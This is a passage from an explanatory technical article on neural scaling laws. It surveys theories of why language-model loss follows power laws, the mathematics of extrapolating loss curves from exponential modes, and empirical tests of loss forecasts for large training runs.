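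*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent theory based on measured properties of text, and argues that more data lets a model use words further back. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). In a dataset of P tokens, random fluctuations in the measured correlations are about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). As context grows, the gap between the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ). Substituting the distance above for n gives a reducible loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

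The theory has no free parameters, and its predictions matched the data exponents of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. But it assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its usable distance. The estimates of γ (0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia) come from the losses of trained models, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible. According to the theory, the next thing a model learns is to use slightly more distant context, and improvement stops when the usable distance reaches the longest context the model can process, unless developers raise that limit.

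Loss can follow a power law even when the data do not. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links. They then trained two-layer versions of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, to predict the next point of a random walk. Neither the frequencies of the points nor those of the transitions followed a power law, but the loss did, with exponents of about 0.75 for data and 1.03 for model size. For the data curves, the squared error of the best exponential fit was 24 times that of the power-law fit. A straight line on logarithmic axes is therefore no evidence that the data contain a power law. These exponents are much larger than the Chinchilla values, so the experiment does not explain why the curves for language are so shallow.

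### More features than dimensions

A language model represents the text so far as a list of a few thousand numbers, but it has to distinguish tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens and many more concepts. Networks manage this through *superposition*, in which features have overlapping directions instead of a separate dimension each. The overlap causes interference, so activating one feature slightly activates others.

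Superposition leads to a power law in the network's width m, the length of that list. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the error from interference falls as 1/m. Liu adds a similar argument for depth, that layers reduce error mainly by averaging, so the loss falls as one over the number of layers. The number of parameters N is proportional to width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the loss falls as N^(−1/3), close to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. Liu fitted about 200 of the Chinchilla runs and obtained exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth.

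*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports a separate estimate of 0.91 ± 0.04 for the width exponent in open language models. It cautions that this estimate supports an account of the models' output layer but does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The inverse-width law also depends partly on the data. In simulations where feature frequencies fell steeply enough with rank, the exponent depended on how steeply they fell.

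Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied how superposition affects the within-run curve. Their toy model has to reproduce 1,024 features, where feature i appears with frequency proportional to i^(−a) and is multiplied by an importance i^(−b). Without superposition, each feature has its own dimension and its loss decays independently. The total loss is then the familiar sum of exponentials, with rates proportional to i^(−a) and initial losses proportional to i^(−(a+2b)). The power-law exponent is (a + 2b − 1)/a, which is again 1/3 for a = 1.5 and b = 0.

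Forcing the features through a random projection into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions brought the exponent in the middle of training to about 1, whatever the values of a and b. The exponent increased most when frequencies fell slowly. With a = 1.1 and b = 0, for example, it is 0.09 without superposition.

The projection mixes rare and common features, so every trainable weight receives signals from both. Without superposition, the model had learned about 400 features after 1,000 units of training time and had hardly started learning the others. With superposition, the losses on all 1,024 features fell together. Liu compares the first case to a basket that fills with bricks one by one, and the second to a bottle that holds a mixture of gases.

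If language models learned this way, they would not learn features one after another, so the curve would contain no information about an order of learning. The loss would level off at a value set by the network's width, and reducing it further would require a wider network. Interference disappears once the network has a dimension for every feature, but nobody knows how many features language requires. Liu found that overlaps between token representations keep shrinking as models get wider, with no sign of levelling off.

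The result on training time may not apply directly to language models. Chen and colleagues used a squared error and a fixed random projection, whereas language models learn their representations. They also could not explain why the exponent is 1. Their simplified linear analysis explains why features are learned at similar rates, but the exponent appeared only after they added a nonlinearity and a bias to the output. Loss also falls much more slowly in language models than an exponent of 1 implies, so if superposition operates in them, a slower process must dominate the later part of training.

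### Softmax and sharply peaked predictions

The softmax function may cause training to slow down. It exponentiates the network's outputs, called logits, and divides each result by their sum. To give one token a probability close to 1, the network must therefore make that token's logit much larger than all the others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, show that this requirement and cross-entropy loss can together be enough to produce a power law.

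In this experiment, a one-layer "student" network was trained to reproduce the probabilities of a fixed "teacher" network of the same design. Let β be the typical size of the student's logits and β* that of the teacher's. A large β* means the teacher's probabilities are sharply peaked. If the student's weights start very small, they quickly align in direction with the teacher's and then mainly have to grow. The derivation assumes this alignment is perfect, so only β changes.

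Most inputs have a clear winner among the tokens, and the student's loss on them is tiny. The remaining loss comes from close calls, where the two largest logits would nearly tie. The larger β is, the smaller the gap that the student can resolve, and the share of inputs that are still too close is proportional to 1/β. As long as β is large but far below β*, then, the loss is about c/β for some constant c. The slope of the loss with respect to β has size c/β², so gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to 1/β². It follows that β³ grows in proportion to training time τ, which gives

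L(τ) ∝ 1/β ∝ τ^(−1/3)

Here τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far.

In experiments, students of sharply peaked teachers followed this law, while the loss for flat teachers fell roughly exponentially. Liu and colleagues then gave the teacher's weights a power-law spectrum and varied its exponent from 0 to 2, but the loss exponent stayed at 1/3. With squared error, the loss exponent would have changed with the spectrum. The toy model has only a few thousand weights, so its data are not unboundedly complex. This makes it a counterexample to Hutter's conjecture, at least over the limited stretch of training where the law holds.

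The evidence from language models is mixed. Liu and colleagues evaluated Pythia models at many points during training and subtracted a fitted floor from each loss curve. The resulting curves nearly coincided and fell with exponents close to 1/3. Liu and Gore report exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 for four models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The Olmo models, another open family, behaved similarly. These fits exclude the earliest part of training, and the floor is fitted separately for each model.

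Other fits give exponents that differ from 1/3. Kaplan and colleagues found 0.76 for training steps, though they corrected for batch size and treated the floor differently. Barkeshli and colleagues found data exponents near 0.5 when they trained two-layer transformers on language. Even Liu's own fit to the Chinchilla runs gives 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, three standard errors below 1/3. Liu attributes the difference to the learning rates, because the amount of data is only roughly proportional to τ.

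Language may also not be peaked enough for the derivation to apply over a long stretch of training. Liu and colleagues take the Chinchilla formula's irreducible loss, 1.69 nats, as an upper limit on the average entropy of the next token. For normally distributed logits, this requires a β* of at least 6.87, while the peaked regime starts at about 4.55. If β* were exactly 6.87, the logits could grow by a factor of only 1.5 within the regime, which takes 3.4 times as much training. The true β* may be larger, and real logits are not normally distributed, but the estimate alone does not explain a long power law. In Pythia, the logits also stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept following the one-third law. Liu and colleagues suggest that the direction of the weights was still improving. They saw the same behaviour in the toy model but could not derive the exponent for that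 case.

Under the one-third law, a model improves by learning to choose between plausible tokens that are ever harder to tell apart, in all subjects at once. Liu argues that the power laws in time, width and depth will not level off above the irreducible loss at any finite scale. But progress could become faster than a power law. In the toy model, the loss starts to fall exponentially once the student comes close to the teacher. A new architecture could also change the exponents. Liu suggests having the model choose a group of likely tokens first and then a token within it, which would make each distribution less peaked. Combining this with layers that build on one another instead of averaging might at best change the exponent for compute from 1/6 to 1/2.

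### One line, several futures

An exponent of 1/3 fits every explanation in this table. The exponent is on training time in the modes, skills and softmax explanations, and on model size in the other two.

| Explanation | What gives an exponent of 1/3 | What improves next | How the power law ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential modes | a = b = 1.5 | Mostly modes with rates near 1/t; slower ones are already decaying | Exponential fall after the slowest mode, or a floor set by model size |
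| Discrete skills | α = 0.5 | The most common missing skill, abruptly | Improvement stops with the last skill |
| Data manifold | d = 12 | Finer distinctions everywhere | No finer variation is left in the data |
| Superposition | Width and depth grow together | All features at once | The network has a dimension for every feature |
| Softmax | Sharply peaked predictions | Close calls between likely tokens | Exponential fall near the true probabilities |

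Changing the data is the most direct way to tell these explanations apart. If modes or skills cause the power law, training on text with different frequencies should change the exponent, whereas if softmax or superposition causes it, only the height of the curve should change. Barkeshli and colleagues ran a similar experiment, replacing real text with the output of progressively simpler language models, ending with a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one. The exponent for model size changed steadily, as data-based theories predict. The exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5, which suggests a mechanism that is insensitive to the kind of data, though the predicted value was one third.

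Training on repeated data would also help distinguish these mechanisms. In the quantization model, a quantum that is too rare in the training set stays unlearned however many times the model trains on that set. Liu and Gore argue that the number of training steps is the real limit, so a sufficiently diverse dataset could be reused.

Researchers could help distinguish these explanations within a single run by tracking the loss on groups of predictions across closely spaced checkpoints. If the model learns discrete skills, the loss on each group would plateau and then drop sharply, at a time that depends on the skill's frequency. With exponential modes, the losses would decline from the start at very different rates, and with features in superposition, they would decline together. The groups would have to be narrow, because a prediction that depends on many skills improves gradually under every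 explanation. The decisive test of the softmax explanation is to replace softmax or flatten the target distributions, which should remove the one-third law if the explanation is correct.

More than one mechanism may shape the loss curve of a single run. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of language control the early phase, when predictions are still fairly flat, and that softmax controls the later phase. They give data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 for the early phase and about 1/3 for the later one. Ten times as much training would leave 65 to 72 percent of the reducible loss at the early exponents, but only 46 percent at the later one. A forecaster who extended the early part of such a curve would greatly underestimate how much the loss would fall.

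## What a loss curve reveals about modes not yet learned

If exponential modes cause the power law, a perfectly measured loss curve would be enough to work out the mode spectrum. The slow modes determine how much loss further training can still remove, and when. But small measurement errors destroy almost all the information about them, so curves that agree within measurement error up to the present can differ several-fold later.

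### From the curve back to the spectrum

Let L(t) again be the reducible loss after training time t. The sum of exponentials is a special case of an integral over all possible rates r:

L(t) = ∫ e^(−rt) dσ(r), with r running from 0 to infinity

Here the spectrum σ is the distribution of the initial loss over decay rates r. The integral is the *Laplace transform* of σ, so recovering σ from the loss curve means inverting that transform. For a pure power law t^(−β), the spectrum is smooth, with density r^(β−1)/Γ(β). McLean (2016) starts from this formula in *Exponential Sum Approximations for t^(−β)*.

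Bernstein's theorem identifies the curves that have such a spectrum. A function is *completely monotone* if it is never negative and its derivatives alternate in sign, so it falls, the fall slows, the slowing weakens, and so on for every higher derivative. Bernstein proved that these are exactly the functions that can be formed by adding decaying exponentials in positive amounts. *On feasibility of extrapolation of completely monotone functions* (Brown and Grabovsky, 2024) uses a version that includes a decay rate of zero, which contributes a constant.

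The theorem gives a quick test of whether a positive mixture of exponential modes could produce a loss curve. If the loss on some group of predictions stays on a plateau and then drops, its curve is not completely monotone, so no such mixture can produce it. The S-shaped skill curves of Nam and colleagues fail the test for this reason. Every positive mixture of exponentials passes, including a power law, so passing gives little information about which rates are present.

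Two different spectra never produce exactly the same loss curve, even over a short interval, so a forecaster with perfect data could recover every mode, including those that had barely begun to decay. But exponentials with similar rates are hard to tell apart. The curves e^(−t) and e^(−1.2t), for instance, never differ by more than 0.07, and a small change in the weights of neighbouring modes can hide most of that difference.

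The mathematician Cornelius Lanczos gave the classic demonstration in 1956. He added three exponentials with rates of 1, 3 and 5:

0.0951e^(−t) + 0.8607e^(−3t) + 1.5576e^(−5t)

In *On Fitting Exponentials by Nonlinear Least Squares*, Varah (1982) computed this sum at 33 points between t = 0 and t = 3.2 and fitted only two exponentials to it. The best fit had rates of about 1.5 and 4.5 and missed the data by no more than a few thousandths, on a curve that starts at 2.51. It left out one of the three modes and got both remaining rates wrong. If each data point could be off by 0.001, rates of 1.27 and 4.33 would be acceptable, as would 1.8 and 4.6. Varah considered numerical results with three or more exponentials "almost certainly meaningless".

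The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same sum to test statistical software. Its *Lanczos3* dataset gives 24 values to five digits, and the fitted formula has the correct number of exponentials, three. The best-fitting weight for the slowest exponential is still 9 percent too low, at 0.0868. Training losses are much noisier than these values, and nobody knows how many modes a language model has.

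### How few modes can imitate a power law

Numerical analysts use this insensitivity to replace power laws with short sums of exponentials, which take much less computation to update. Beylkin and Monzón (2005), in *On approximation of functions by exponential sums*, proved that, for a given accuracy, the number of exponentials needs to grow only with the logarithm of the range covered. Extending the range from a factor of a thousand to a factor of a million therefore roughly doubles the number of exponentials.

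*Approximation by exponential sums revisited* (Beylkin and Monzón, 2010) divides the power law's smooth spectrum into equal steps on a logarithmic scale of rates and puts one exponential at each step. If the series of exponentials continues in both directions, the relative error stays below the same limit at all times. For an exponent of 0.3, the error is about 2 percent with one exponential per factor of ten in rate and about 0.02 percent with two. So about a dozen modes, plus a few at the ends, can match a power law over six factors of ten too closely for anyone to detect the difference in a training run.

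*Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials* (Bochud and Challet, 2008) shows that each slower exponential added to the sum extends the range of the good fit by a constant factor. In financial markets, the influence of past price swings fades roughly as a power law, and the paper cites a study that fitted this decay with only five timescales, from 0.18 to 28 business days.

McLean's calculations show how little the slow end of a spectrum affects the curve. He approximated t^(−0.75) over seven orders of magnitude in t, using 102 exponentials, to about one part in a hundred million. Replacing the 65 slowest with only 6 hardly increased the error. Merging the 47 slowest into one changed the curve by less than one part in a billion, although their rates spanned almost ten orders of magnitude.

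### Three spectra with the same past

The slow modes that have barely affected the curve so far matter most to a forecaster. Suppose the reducible loss has followed t^(−0.3) up to the present time T, and measure all losses as multiples of L(T). Modes with rates below 1/(10T) have each lost less than 10 percent of their initial loss. Integrating the density r^(−0.7)/Γ(0.3) over these rates gives their combined loss, which was 0.558 at the start of training and is 0.546 at T. So about 55 percent of the remaining reducible loss is in modes that have hardly begun to decay.

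If we freeze these slow modes by setting their rates to zero, the loss is higher by the amount those modes would have lost. This difference grows with time, but at T it is only about 1.3 percent of L(T), because the slow modes' loss would have fallen from 0.558 to 0.546. At 100T, the power law gives a loss of 100^(−0.3) = 0.25. With the slow modes frozen, the loss is 0.56, because the fast modes' loss is gone and the frozen modes' loss has not changed.

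We can also merge the slow modes into a single mode with the same initial loss and average rate, 0.023/T. This changes the curve up to T by only 0.02 percent of L(T), but at 100T most of the merged mode has decayed and the loss is 0.06.

| Training time | Power law | Slow modes frozen | Slow modes merged into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| T/10 | 1.995 | 1.997 | 1.995 |
| T | 1.000 | 1.013 | 1.000 |
| 10T | 0.501 | 0.601 | 0.486 |
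| 100T | 0.251 | 0.558 | 0.056 |

In the Chinchilla formula, the data term for 1.4 trillion training tokens is 0.163 nats. If that loss behaved as in the table, freezing the slow modes would change the curve up to T by at most 0.002 nats, a tenth of the variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimated between runs with different random seeds. After 100 times as much training, the three forecasts would be 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01 nats.

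### Slow modes that look like irreducible loss

A frozen mode adds a constant to the loss, and so does irreducible loss. In the example, the loss curve with frozen slow modes is therefore the same as one without those modes and with an irreducible loss of 1.78 nats instead of 1.69. A forecaster with data only up to T has to choose between these floors, and the choice largely determines the long-range forecast.

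Forecasters usually assume that the loss is a constant plus a power law, and they estimate the floor by fitting that constant. Measurements in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) show that such an estimate can be fragile. One model, with 100 million parameters, had a short warmup, in which the learning rate rose gradually to its peak, and then trained at a constant learning rate. Its loss was 3.370 after 250,000 updates, 3.337 after 500,000 and 3.311 after a million.

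The first doubling of training lowered the loss by 0.033 and the second by 0.026. If the loss follows a power law plus a constant floor, the ratio of the second drop to the first is 2^(−β), which gives an exponent β of 0.34 and a floor of 3.21. If the middle measurement had been 0.001 higher, the exponent would be 0.25 and the floor 3.17. If it had been 0.001 lower, they would be 0.44 and 3.24. More measurements would reduce the effect of random errors, but only if the assumed formula is correct.

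None of these floors can be the irreducible loss of the text, because a model with 350 million parameters in the same study reached a loss of 2.983 with the same type of tokenizer and test text from the same source. The floor of a single run can include loss that the model is too small to remove, noise from a learning rate that never falls, and loss from modes that are too slow to show up. Training other models can expose the first, and lowering the learning rate can expose the second. The slow modes are harder to separate because the obvious way is to train for much longer.

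Topollai and Choromanska could partly avoid the problem because they only wanted to know which warmup length would give the lowest loss. One of their methods subtracted one run's loss from another's, which cancelled the floor. Someone forecasting the loss itself cannot do this.

### What the value and slope guarantee

The mode picture does guarantee something about the future, even without a power law. Suppose a forecaster knows the irreducible loss and has measured L(T) and its slope exactly. Let w_k be the share of L(T) that belongs to mode k, so the shares add up to 1. Each mode falls at its own rate r_k, so the relative slope of the whole curve is the average rate of the remaining loss:

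−L′(T)/L(T) = Σ w_k r_k

A power law with an exponent of 0.3 has an average rate of 0.3/T at time T. Between T and 10T, mode k shrinks by a further factor of e^(−9r_kT), which gives

L(10T)/L(T) = Σ w_k e^(−9r_kT)

The exponential function is convex, so an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). The ratio is therefore at least e^(−9 × 0.3) = e^(−2.7), or about 0.07. It equals this minimum if all the remaining loss is in one mode with a rate of 0.3/T.

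At the other extreme, almost all the remaining loss could be in modes so slow that they barely change before 10T, and a tiny share in a very fast mode could account for the entire slope at T. Making that share smaller and the mode faster brings the ratio as close to 1 as desired. The reducible loss at 10T therefore lies between 0.07 and 1 times its value at T, while the power law predicts 0.50 times.

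The guarantee is more useful for short extrapolations. At 2T, the loss must be between 0.74 and 1 times its present value, and the power law gives 0.81. At 100T, the lower limit is practically zero.

Knowing derivatives of the curve beyond its slope narrows the range slowly. If the forecaster also knew the exact curvature of the power law at T, the upper limit at 10T would fall from 1 to 0.77. Knowing the third derivative exactly would raise the lower limit from 0.07 to 0.22. However, each differentiation of a noisy curve amplifies its noise.

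Brown and Grabovsky ask how much the whole curve up to T can help if every measurement has some error. They look for two completely monotone functions that agree up to T to within a relative precision ε but differ as much as possible at a later time t. For small ε, the largest difference shrinks roughly as ε^γ, where

γ = (2/π) arcsin(T/t)

At t = 2T, γ is 1/3, so measurements that are ten times as precise reduce the worst-case difference by about half. At t = 10T, γ is 0.064, and the same improvement in precision reduces the difference by only 14 percent. Halving the difference there would require measurements more than 50,000 times as precise.

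These figures describe how the worst-case forecasting error scales. They don't measure the typical error, which may be smaller because a real spectrum need not be the worst one. But the formula shows that cleaner loss data alone cannot make a forecast for ten times as much training much more reliable. The forecast also needs an assumption about the slow modes.

### When extrapolation is justified

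The warmup study states the required assumption in a proposition. It concerns gradient descent on a quadratic loss, where a mode's rate is proportional to its curvature h. Suppose that close to h = 0 the initial loss has a density proportional to h^(p−1). If the learning rate rises steadily from zero during the first W steps and then stays constant, the loss from these modes approaches a constant times

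(t − W/2)^(−p)

A warmup step counts as half a step because the learning rate during warmup averages half its peak. Apart from that adjustment, the exponent p depends only on the spectrum near zero.

Topollai and Choromanska point out that a power law can last forever only if some of the loss comes from modes with arbitrarily small curvature. They borrow the spectrum's form from earlier theoretical work and do not measure it in their language models, so they identify what would justify extrapolation but do not show that language models meet that condition.

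Continuing a power law means assuming that the spectrum keeps the same form towards zero rate. Forecasting the loss at a particular time, such as 100T, requires only knowing how much loss there is at rates down to about 1/(100T), and the total for everything slower. The exact distribution of the slower modes hardly matters, because they will have barely decayed by then. Their total does matter, because under the power law, modes slower than 1/(1000T) would still make up 55 percent of the loss at 100T.

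### The case for expecting continuation

None of this makes it unreasonable to extend the line. The same wide bounds applied at smaller values of T, where a tenfold increase in training data, model size or compute could have taken the curve almost anywhere within them. Instead, the curve repeatedly stayed close to the power law. Novikov describes exponents that remain stable while resources grow by five or six orders of magnitude. The arrangements of slow modes that would break the power law are possible at every T, but they did not appear over that range.

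Laplace's rule of succession puts a rough number on this argument. After n successes and no failures, it gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next trial will succeed. After six tenfold increases without a break, the probability is 7/8 for one more and 7/9 for two more. The 7/8 is far more encouraging than a guarantee of "between 0.07 and 1", but it is only a starting point, because the rule treats the increases as interchangeable trials and leaves out everything known about why a power law might end.

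Larger models provide further support, because they have repeatedly reached a loss below the floor of a smaller model's curve, as the 350-million-parameter model did in the warmup study. In those cases the floor was not the true limit, and there was more to learn that the smaller model's curve could not show. It would be a coincidence if there were nothing more to learn just beyond the largest model trained so far.

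The warmup study also includes a successful extrapolation. Topollai and Choromanska used the first 50,000 or 75,000 updates of three runs to predict the best warmup lengths for training runs of up to a million updates. At the two higher of three peak learning rates, their choices produced a lower loss than two common rules of thumb at every run length tested. At the lowest rate, they roughly matched the better rule. They were predicting how warmup lengths would rank, which is easier than predicting the loss itself.

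This inductive evidence has two weaknesses. The past successes are not independent, since most of the models had similar architectures and learned from similar text. If human writing contains a limited supply of slow modes, all the curves will reach the same limit, and they may show little sign of it beforehand. The evidence also gets weaker the further the curve is extrapolated. Six successful tenfold increases are a good reason to expect a seventh, but a much weaker reason to expect six more.

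The curve's regularity is stronger evidence that it will continue than it is for any one mechanism that could produce it. A forecaster can accept the inductive argument and predict the loss at 10T without believing in modes. But forecasting a capability threshold requires knowing what the model will have learned by then, and the predicted loss doesn't provide that.

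## How far loss itself can be extrapolated

Several teams have predicted the loss of a large training run and then compared the prediction with the result. The best forecasts missed by less than one percent, even though each large run used over a hundred times as much compute as any run its forecast was based on.

Stating forecast errors as percentages of total loss makes the forecasts look better than they are, because most of a large model's loss is irreducible. According to the Chinchilla formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.94 nats, of which only 0.25 is reducible. An error of 1 percent of the total loss is 0.019 nats, or 8 percent of the reducible loss. Removing that much loss would take about 57 percent more training tokens. An error of 0.2 percent corresponds to about 9 percent more tokens.

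### Forecasts from smaller models

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early test. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using its early losses, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a power law with a constant, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, to the final losses of smaller models trained with the same methods. Each of these models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A plot shows GPT-4's loss very close to the fitted curve, but OpenAI gave no numerical error.

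OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only with pass rates above zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model used in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The method therefore could not have forecast when an ability that the smaller models lacked would first appear.

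Later tests reported their prediction errors. Marin, an open project for training language models, registered a forecast for its largest Delphi model in advance, according to its model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. *Predict before you train* (2026) tested a scaling law on models trained on particle-physics data instead of text. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used the smaller runs behind the Chinchilla formula to predict the larger ones.

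| Predicted models | Runs behind the forecast | Extrapolation | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Smaller models trained with the same methods | At least 10,000 times the compute | Not published |
| Largest Delphi model, 25 billion parameters | Smaller Delphi models | 300 times the compute | Within 0.2% |
| Five particle-physics models | 136 combinations of compute and model size | Up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
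| 23 Chinchilla-study models above 4 billion parameters | 221 models of up to 4 billion parameters | Larger models only | 1.3% on average |

The Delphi forecast relied on a strict recipe. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the recipe maps each compute budget to a model configuration and uses a fixed rule to adjust the learning rate as the number of training tokens grows.

Loss in the Chinchilla-study runs follows a power law only approximately. A quadratic surface on logarithmic axes reduced the average error from 1.3 to 0.8 percent. But a quadratic eventually reverses direction, so fitting these runs more closely does not mean it would better predict the loss of models thousands of times larger.

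### Why a single run's curve cannot simply be extended

All of these forecasts use the final losses of finished runs. A forecast that extends the loss curve of an unfinished run has to account for the learning-rate schedule. Noise from random batches keeps the parameters jittering around their best values, and this jitter raises the loss more when the learning rate is higher. When developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, the jitter shrinks and the loss drops by an amount that the earlier part of the curve does not show.

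Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. In one experiment, they trained a model for 8,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and then cut the rate to 0.00009. They compared it with a model that stayed at 0.0003, matching the two runs at points where their learning rates, summed over the steps so far, were equal. The cut gradually lowered the loss by about 0.09 nats. By comparison, the losses of three small models that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.001.

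A common schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave, from its peak to a tenth of the peak. Halfway through the run, the rate is 55 percent of its peak, so half of the total reduction remains. But the steps so far account for 76 percent of the sum of all learning rates, and this sum determines how far the slow modes have decayed. The second half of the run therefore contains much less of the slow progress than the first but an equal reduction in learning rate, and a straight line fitted to the first half does not account for either.

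The multi-power law treats the two effects separately:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S(t)^(−α) − R(t)

S(t) is the sum of all learning rates up to step t. The first two terms describe a run with a constant learning rate, and R(t) adds up the benefits of every reduction so far. Lowering the rate from η to η′ contributes

B(η − η′) × [1 − (1 + C·s/η′^γ)^(−β)]

where s is the sum of the learning rates since that reduction. The benefit starts at zero and approaches B(η − η′) as training continues. The law has seven fitted constants: L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ.

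Luo and colleagues found the formula by experiment but also derived a similar one for noisy gradient descent on a quadratic loss. The derivation assumes that curvature, initial error and noise follow power-law distributions, much like the mode spectrum in the simplest account of scaling. In that setting, B is proportional to the noise.

The law was fitted to three training runs of at most 24,000 steps, then used to predict the loss curves of runs with other learning-rate schedules or up to 72,000 steps. For models with 25 million to 400 million parameters, the average error was 0.004 to 0.005 nats, and the worst errors were 0.4 to 0.7 percent. The law was also used to forecast the final loss of a 128,000-step run, more than five times as long as any run in the fit. Its error was less than a third that of a Chinchilla-type law relating loss to the number of steps, which took about five times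 as much compute to fit. Accuracy declined for long runs and high peak learning rates. The forecaster also has to know the schedule in advance, which is easy for a developer but often impossible for an outsider.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can forecast training runs, also illustrates the importance of a run's settings. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received the early losses of a very small model and predicted eight later ones. Its average error was 0.045 nats when it also received the model's configuration and 0.58 nats when it received only those losses.

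### What the early part of a run adds

Runs with the same schedule can have loss curves of nearly the same shape. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) rescales the loss curves of models of different sizes so that training compute and loss both equal 1 at the end of each run. If every model trains for the best length for its size, the rescaled curves coincide, or "collapse". When the learning rate decays during training, the rescaled curves differ less between models than between random seeds.

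A collapse can be used to forecast the final loss of an unfinished run. Small runs show the common shape, including the drop from the falling learning rate. If the rescaled loss on that shared curve is 1.2 when a fifth of the compute is used up, a large run with a loss of 2.4 at that point should end at 2.4 / 1.2 = 2.0. This forecast assumes that the large run's loss curve has the same shape.

That assumption often fails. The rescaled curves separate when developers scale the learning rate and similar settings badly. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) finds that the curves of practical language model families collapse only if all members have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters and optimiser settings tuned to that ratio. Meta's Llama 2 models varied in both respects, and their curves do not collapse. When a family's curves do collapse, a departure from the common curve can reveal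 a numerical fault in a large run early enough to repair it.

In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) tested how much early loss measurements improve a forecast for a run still in progress. Marin was training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and had published a scaling law based on four smaller runs. In August 2026 Li and Liu froze their own forecast, which used the same four runs plus five measurements from the first 4 percent of the large run. They compared both forecasts with 14 later measurements, the last taken about 15 percent of the way through training. Marin's law was off by 0.058 nats on average, and their forecast by 0.022. Without the five early measurements, their method would have been off by 0.079, which is worse than Marin's law. The test covers only an early part of the run, and Li and Liu settled the scoring rules after two of the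 14 measurements had arrived.

### New data and repeated data

A change of training data changes the curve, but not beyond recognition. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some of which contained only code and others none at all. They then paired models of the same size that had seen the same number of tokens from different datasets. The two losses followed

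L₁ ≈ K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

where E₀ and E₁ are the estimated irreducible losses on the two datasets. The exponent κ was always between 0.88 and 1.13, so loss fell at similar rates on all the datasets. The factor K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. For each dataset they also trained one model with 3.3 billion parameters, using about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. These models landed close to the extrapolated curves.

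A developer who has trained a large model on one dataset can use this relation to predict how an equally large model would do on another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used it, with only eight small models trained on the new dataset, to predict the large model's loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice questions. On HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, the error was 1.2 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for a separate scaling law fitted to the eight models. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the better of their two methods was off by 10 percent and the separate law by 17 percent. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a plain extrapolation from compute did slightly better than either of their methods. The researchers suspect that poor estimates of the irreducible loss cause many of the failures.

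The main drawback for forecasting is that the method requires an existing model as large as the one in question. It extends a known result to new data, but it does not predict the loss at a scale that nobody has reached.

If a developer runs out of new text and trains on the same tokens again, the Chinchilla formula forecasts too low a loss, because its D counts repeated tokens as if they were new. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* that with a fixed dataset, adding more passes or parameters eventually leads to overfitting, in which the model learns peculiarities of its training text that do not carry over to other text. When they raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to about 30 times the usual strength, loss again fell as a power law in model size. Measurements from the old training recipe could not have predicted this new curve.

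Formulas that account for repeated data have had mixed success. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits one to models with 14 million and 30 million parameters and tests it on models with 60 million to 600 million, with up to 64 passes over the data. The typical error is about 8 percent, compared with 5 percent within the fitted range. *InfoLaw* (2026), which also accounts for text quality, reports an average error of 0.15 percent and a maximum of 0.96 percent on data mixtures and model sizes outside the fit, up to 7 billion parameters. A forecast can therefore stay accurate when the data changes if the formula includes what changed and the small runs varied it.

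### How firmly small runs determine a forecast

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both fitted smooth curves to hundreds of models, but the model sizes they recommend diverge when extrapolated. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommendations differ by a factor of five.

Hoffmann's team blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, but later researchers found other causes. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, list differences in how the teams counted compute, how long they warmed up the learning rate, and how they tuned other settings at each scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) adds that Kaplan's team left out the parameters of the embedding layers, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. These parameters make up a larger share of small models, so omitting them distorts the slope.

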